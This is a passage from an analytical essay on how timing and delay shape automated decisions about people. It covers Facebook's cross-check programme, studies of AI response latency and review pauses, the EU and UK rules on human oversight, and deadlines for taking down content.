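Facebook ran a system of this kind called cross-check, or XCheck. An ordinary user's post usually came down as soon as Facebook's software flagged it, but a flagged post by a listed politician or celebrity stayed up until better-trained employees had looked at it. The Wall Street Journal exposed the programme in 2021, using documents leaked by the former product manager Frances Haugen, and reported that it had covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020. The newspaper also quoted a 2019 internal review that called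 the favouritism "not publicly defensible", a passage reproduced in Platformer's *The real scandal inside Facebook's cross-check program*.

Meta's *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021) explains that the company built cross-check to avoid removing posts by mistake. Meta was making about 100 million attempts a day to enforce its content rules, so even 99% accuracy would have meant a million mistakes a day.

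That calculation comes from the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its content decisions. In December 2022 the Board found that cross-check served Meta's business interests more directly than human rights, and that decisions took more than five days on average. Decisions averaged 12 days for posts by American users and 17 days for Afghanistan and Syria, and one post waited 222 days, according to Chan (2022), in *Meta oversight board says VIP moderation system needs major overhaul*.

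Posts spent some of those days waiting in cross-check's backlog, with no one reviewing them. Meta gave the Oversight Board no information showing that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than others. The record therefore shows unequal treatment and long delays, but not better judgment. Listed users still gained reviewers who could apply all of Meta's rules, including exceptions that ordinary users' posts seldom received. Their posts also stayed online during the delay, when many people were likely to see them.

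The delay helped the people who posted, but not necessarily anyone else. Cross-check led to billions of views of posts that Facebook would otherwise have taken down, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board finds cross-check puts 'business concerns' ahead of human rights*. Susser defines temporal fairness in terms of the people judged, which leaves out the target of a harassing post. If Facebook had given every user the same five-day wait, it would have treated them equally and left far more abuse online. The Oversight Board proposed removing or hiding severe content during the extra review, which would give reviewers time without leaving the post visible.

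Meta agreed to separate users listed for human rights reasons from those listed for business reasons wherever possible. In its response, Meta refused to let users apply for protection and said it had no plans to publish all of its detailed criteria, arguing that people would exploit them. It also said it had sped up decisions and reduced the risk of backlogs. Since late 2021 it has selected some posts for extra review because of their content rather than their author, so users who aren't on the list can also benefit. The list remained in use after the controversy. Meta renamed that part of the programme "Secondary Sensitive Entity Review" in April 2024 and still used that name in an October 2024 update.

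Whether a slow decision is a privilege depends on what happens during the wait. Voters in a queue cannot vote until the wait ends, and Susser, following Elizabeth Cohen, argues that making some people wait longer than others treats their time as less valuable. At Facebook, the favoured users waited longer, but this benefited them because celebrities' posts stayed online in the meantime.

Car loans show how valuable a grace period can be. Susser cites a 2014 New York Times report on devices that let lenders disable a car remotely the moment a borrower misses a payment. Lenders use them mainly on "subprime" borrowers, who have poor credit records, while people with better scores get time to catch up. The report is too old to show how common the practice is now. Lenders could set the same devices to wait a week before disabling the car. So even if the devices make it possible to lend to people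 who would otherwise be refused, as a lender might argue, that could justify installing them but not cutting off the car at once.

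## Time for human review: experiments and legal rules

A lender that waits a week before disabling a car gives the borrower a chance to pay. Many rules on automated decisions depend on a different kind of delay, in which a person checks the software's output. That check costs money and makes people wait longer for an answer, so it ought to improve decisions, or at least catch some bad ones.

### Whether more time improves judgment

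A delay can make an AI's answer seem more thoughtful without changing the answer. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, gave 240 American adults an AI assistant to help with writing or advice tasks. Everyone used the same model, GPT-4o, but the software held back each reply so that it began to appear after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. People in the 2-second group rated the replies 5.76 out of 7 for thoughtfulness, compared with 6.09 in the 9-second group and 6.11 in the 20-second group. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing.

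The effect was small, about a third of a point, and the delay made no clear difference to how much people trusted the assistant or how they used it. People also found the replies more useful after 9 seconds than after 2, but the researchers compared seven ratings, so one weak result could easily be chance. Participants had no deadline or boss, which may have made them unusually patient. Only five said they had used the wait productively, for example to plan their next question.

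Tan and colleagues suggest that developers might slow some replies on purpose, but warn that this can become deceptive. The risk seems greater when software judges people. If an agency waited three days to send each automated refusal, many applicants would probably assume that a person had considered their case. The delay would improve their lived time, but only by misleading them about how the agency made the decision.

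A pause may do more good when the person deciding has something to think about. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had people answer 30 science questions, first alone and then after seeing advice from a simulated AI that was right 71% of the time. After each question, participants learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI out of 10. Whenever someone in one group gave a rating above 8, the researchers asked them to consider the next piece of advice carefully and made them wait 10 seconds before giving a final answer. When trust was this high, the group accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers and gave more accurate final answers than a group with no pause.

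Srinivasan and Thomason also tried a 10-second wait before the advice appeared, with a message that the AI was thinking. They used it when trust was below 5, hoping that people would take good advice more seriously, but it did not help. The two waits are hard to compare because they targeted opposite mistakes. Still, the results fit the idea that a wait does little good unless someone can use it to examine the decision.

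The evidence for pausing is limited. Each group had only 30 people, and the pause came with an instruction to think carefully, which may explain some of the effect. The study's larger gains, including a reduction of up to 38% in misplaced reliance, came from written explanations. The researchers did not test a pause on every question, and people might learn to sit through pauses that frequent. An employer would struggle to copy the design because reviewers rarely find out immediately whether they were right, and the researchers' attempts to infer trust from behaviour worked poorly.

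In another part of the study, doctors also accepted some of the AI's wrong diagnoses, 26% when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. The researchers did not test the pause on doctors.

Waiting also has a drawback, because a correct decision can go out of date. In *StreamDecisionBench*, Lin and Wang (2026) tested AI models on changing text, such as the transcript of a call in which the recorder must stop while a customer reads out card details. The software applies each answer until a newer one arrives, so they measured how much of the time the answer in use was correct.

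In a simple case, we can easily calculate how much delay reduces accuracy. Suppose the right decision changes *K* times in *T* seconds, and a system always answers correctly but *L* seconds late. If *L* is shorter than the gaps between changes, the system is wrong for *L* seconds after each change, and its accuracy is 1 − *KL*/*T*. With ten changes in 100 seconds and a two-second delay, the system is right 80% of the time.

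GPT-6 Astra, at its lowest reasoning setting, was 99.9% accurate when Lin and Wang ignored time. Its score fell to 49.5% when they counted delay and averaged over text that changed at intervals from half a second to eight seconds. Jev, a commercial model that answers in about a quarter of a second, fell only from 62.4% to 58.5% when delay was counted. Faster answers helped only if the model remained accurate enough. Turning off reasoning raised the timed score of GPT-5.6 Terra from 52.1% to 55.5%, but cut that of the related model Luna from 45.5% to 30.9%. When the text changed only every eight seconds, Astra beat all the other single models in the main comparison.

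Most official judgments about people concern facts that change much more slowly than that. If someone's entitlement to a benefit changes once a month, a two-day review leaves the old decision in place for two days in 30. The accuracy score would not capture how serious those two days could be for someone with no money for food. The scenarios were also synthetic and involved no human reviewers, so they show the harm from delay more clearly than the value of review.

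The best result, 69.5%, came from pairing a fast model with Astra, which corrected the fast model's answers. Lin and Wang calculated this from separate recordings and did not run the two together. A similar arrangement might suit some decisions about people, with software taking a provisional step that a person soon confirms or reverses. It would work badly if the first answers were poor, or if someone still acted on the original alert after it was corrected, as happened at Kenwood High School.

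### The reviewer without time

"Decision Time" says little about the people who oversee automated systems. An earlier paper, *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019), is more helpful. It separates whether a person really influences an automated decision from whether someone appears to. Real influence here means meaningful discretion over particular cases, so writing the software doesn't count.

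A process can appear automated when people are doing the work, or appear to involve human judgment when it doesn't. The expenses app Expensify paid people to read receipts that its users thought software was scanning. The paper calls this "faux automation". The reverse is "skeuomorphic humanity", named after design features that imitate older objects, such as the shutter click on a phone camera. One example is a clerk at a motor vehicle office who rejects a driver's digital insurance card because the rules require paper. The driver may plead for an exception, but the clerk has no power to grant one.

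Brennan-Marquez and colleagues identify two harms. The driver wastes an appeal on someone who can't help, and the public can't properly debate whether to automate a decision if it thinks people are already making it. They also mention designers who build delays into fast systems so the systems seem to deliberate.

Applying the paper to hurried reviewers is an inference, because the clerk's problem is a lack of authority rather than time. But the power to overturn a decision is of little use to someone who can't find out which decisions are wrong. A reviewer with two seconds per case can press either button but can't base the choice on the file. Cigna's doctors, who spent an average of 1.2 seconds per claim, were in a similar position. A patient who receives a denial with a doctor's name on it would reasonably believe the doctor had considered the case.

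The comparison is imperfect because a hurried reviewer may still spot and correct a glaring error, which the clerk cannot do. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues accept that involvement comes in degrees. The time a reviewer needs also depends on the question, and some checks take only seconds. Reviewers need authority as well as time, since the clerk couldn't accept the digital card however much time they had.

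### Rules that protect review time

The clearest official advice on review time comes from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recommends "appropriate and sufficient time for review". It notes that a reviewer can quickly confirm that a photograph shows someone driving, but may need longer to judge whether the driver is breaking the law.

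One of its examples is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019. Staff were supposed to check the notices, but their targets rewarded volume over accuracy, and many processed them without a proper review. Another is a Polish system that sorted jobseekers into categories. Employment advisers could override it, but they had too much work, and some managers discouraged or banned overrides. Under those managers, longer reviews would have done little for jobseekers.

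In May 2026 the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* turned this advice into specific measures. Reviewers should have a maximum workload for each shift and no other tasks while reviewing, and those who make high-stakes or distressing decisions should have mandatory "cool-down" periods. The checklist gives no figures, so an institution could meet the workload requirement with a limit of 4,000 cases per eight-hour shift, or about seven seconds per case. Another item, which may be a better safeguard, calls for planting simulated errors in reviewers' work and recording how accurately and quickly they respond. This would show whether reviewers are using the time they have.

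Neither document is binding. The 2025 report offers no legal interpretation, and the checklist is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions.

The UK's rules are binding but set no minimum time for review. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that Articles 22A to 22D of the UK's data protection law took effect on February 5, 2026. The previous rules banned fully automated decisions with significant effects, apart from narrow exceptions. The new articles are more permissive but require safeguards. People must be able to contest such a decision and obtain human intervention.

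These rules apply only to decisions with "no meaningful human involvement", a test that also appears in the law enforcement provisions under *Automated individual decision-making* (2018). According to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*, a decision falls outside the rules if a person reviews it and has the discretion to change it, but not if that person merely rubber-stamps it. An employer can therefore avoid the safeguards by showing that its reviewers are meaningfully involved. Review times would be useful evidence in a dispute, because a reviewer who spends two seconds on a case is unlikely to be meaningfully involved in it.

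On March 31, 2026, the UK regulator, the ICO, published *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, draft guidance that sets out its interpretation of the new rules and will inform a later statutory code. The same day, the ICO reported on its work with more than 30 employers. These employers often relied on automated recruitment tools without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making*. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* advises employers that a person must be able to influence a decision before it takes effect, but this advice doesn't address how long the review should last.

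Hogan Lovells expected the final guidance in summer 2026. But on November 13 the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. Rijo (2026) reported in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* that the ICO was also collecting evidence about AI agents for the statutory code until November 20.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also leaves out review time. It requires makers of high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring and lending, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, guard against relying on it too much, override it and stop the system. For certain uses of biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A lawyer could argue that Article 14 implies enough time for review, since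 nobody can correctly interpret an output they have no time to read. But it gives managers no figure to use when deciding how many reviewers to hire.

Article 14 is not yet binding. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reported that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices.

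### Rules that demand speed

Lawmakers have been much more precise about how quickly platforms must remove harmful material. Since June 2022, EU authorities have been able to order a platform to take down terrorist content within one hour. A platform that persistently fails to comply risks a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image published without the consent of the person it depicts, once that person makes a valid request. The law also covers realistic fakes. The removal duty took effect in May 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces it.

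Victims have a strong case for such deadlines. Elliston Berry, a student in Texas, was 14 when a classmate made fake nude images of her, and they stayed on Snapchat for about nine months. A deadline gives someone in her position a right that a regulator can enforce, so she doesn't have to depend on a company's goodwill. Copies also multiply quickly. After a gunman livestreamed his attack on mosques in Christchurch in 2019, Facebook said it had removed 1.5 million videos of the attack within 24 hours, most of them at upload. Blocking an upload is ex ante enforcement, and even a short delay would have let more people see the killings.

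The main danger is that platforms will remove lawful material to be safe. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a platform can be penalized for leaving an image up, but the law protects it if it removes a lawful image in good faith. EFF, the digital rights group, warned that the 48-hour deadline is rarely long enough to verify a complaint, so companies, especially small ones, will delete the material instead. Someone could exploit this by reporting a lawful picture they want to suppress.

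The one-hour limit leaves a platform less to decide than the 48-hour limit does, because an EU authority has already judged the content before the hour begins. An American platform receives a request from a private person and must assess it within the 48 hours. The EU's approach works only if the authority judges well, because the platform has little chance to question an order before obeying it. When an order comes from another EU country, the authority in the platform's home country can examine it, but has 72 hours to do so, and the post may be down for all of that time.

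In 2020, France's Constitutional Council struck down a French law with its own one-hour limit because of a similar problem. An appeal did not suspend the removal order, and an hour was too short to get a ruling from a judge. Two years later, the Council upheld the French law that implemented the EU's one-hour rule.

### Deciding where the wait should fall

Susser does not prescribe particular delays. His concepts and the later evidence suggest several options for designers, though he does not propose them himself.

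One option is a waiting period before a decision. A benefits office might wait three days for a payslip, but it would gain nothing by holding a complete application that nobody will look at. The office should also tell applicants whether anyone reviewed their case, so that they don't mistake the delay for careful consideration.

Another option is to set review intervals that differ from the rate at which data arrives. A credit bureau could raise a score as soon as someone repays a debt, but lower it only at a monthly review. Borrowers would benefit from fast updates and have some protection from a single bad week. But lenders would take longer to notice that someone was in trouble, and might charge everyone more to cover the risk.

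An institution can also decide quickly and delay the sanction. If an agency announces on the first of the month that it will stop a payment on the 15th, the recipient has two weeks to point out a mistake. The notice must go out immediately, or the recipient can't use the time. This approach doesn't suit a suspicious bank transfer, because the money could be gone before the delay ends.

The strongest protection is an appeal before the decision takes effect. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it ends their benefits. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, it ruled that the government could end disability benefits without a full hearing first. The Court weighed three factors: what the person stood to lose, how likely a mistake was and how much another procedure would reduce that risk, and the cost to the government.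 The same factors suit automated decisions, although an agency would need to know its software's error rate to assess the second.

The order of events also affects who has a reason to hurry. If a payment continues during an appeal, the agency pays for any delay and has an incentive to speed up the process. If the payment stops first, the recipient bears the cost instead, and the agency can let the appeal drag on. This shift is a case of what Susser calls displacement. However, hearing appeals first may lead people with hopeless cases to appeal just to gain time.

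Hearing an appeal before removing an intimate image would prolong the harm the law is meant to stop. A platform could instead hide the image at once and then promptly let the uploader object. The TAKE IT DOWN Act sets a deadline for removing an image but none for considering whether to restore it. Lawmakers could add one, which would give platforms a reason to check the complaints they had acted on in haste.
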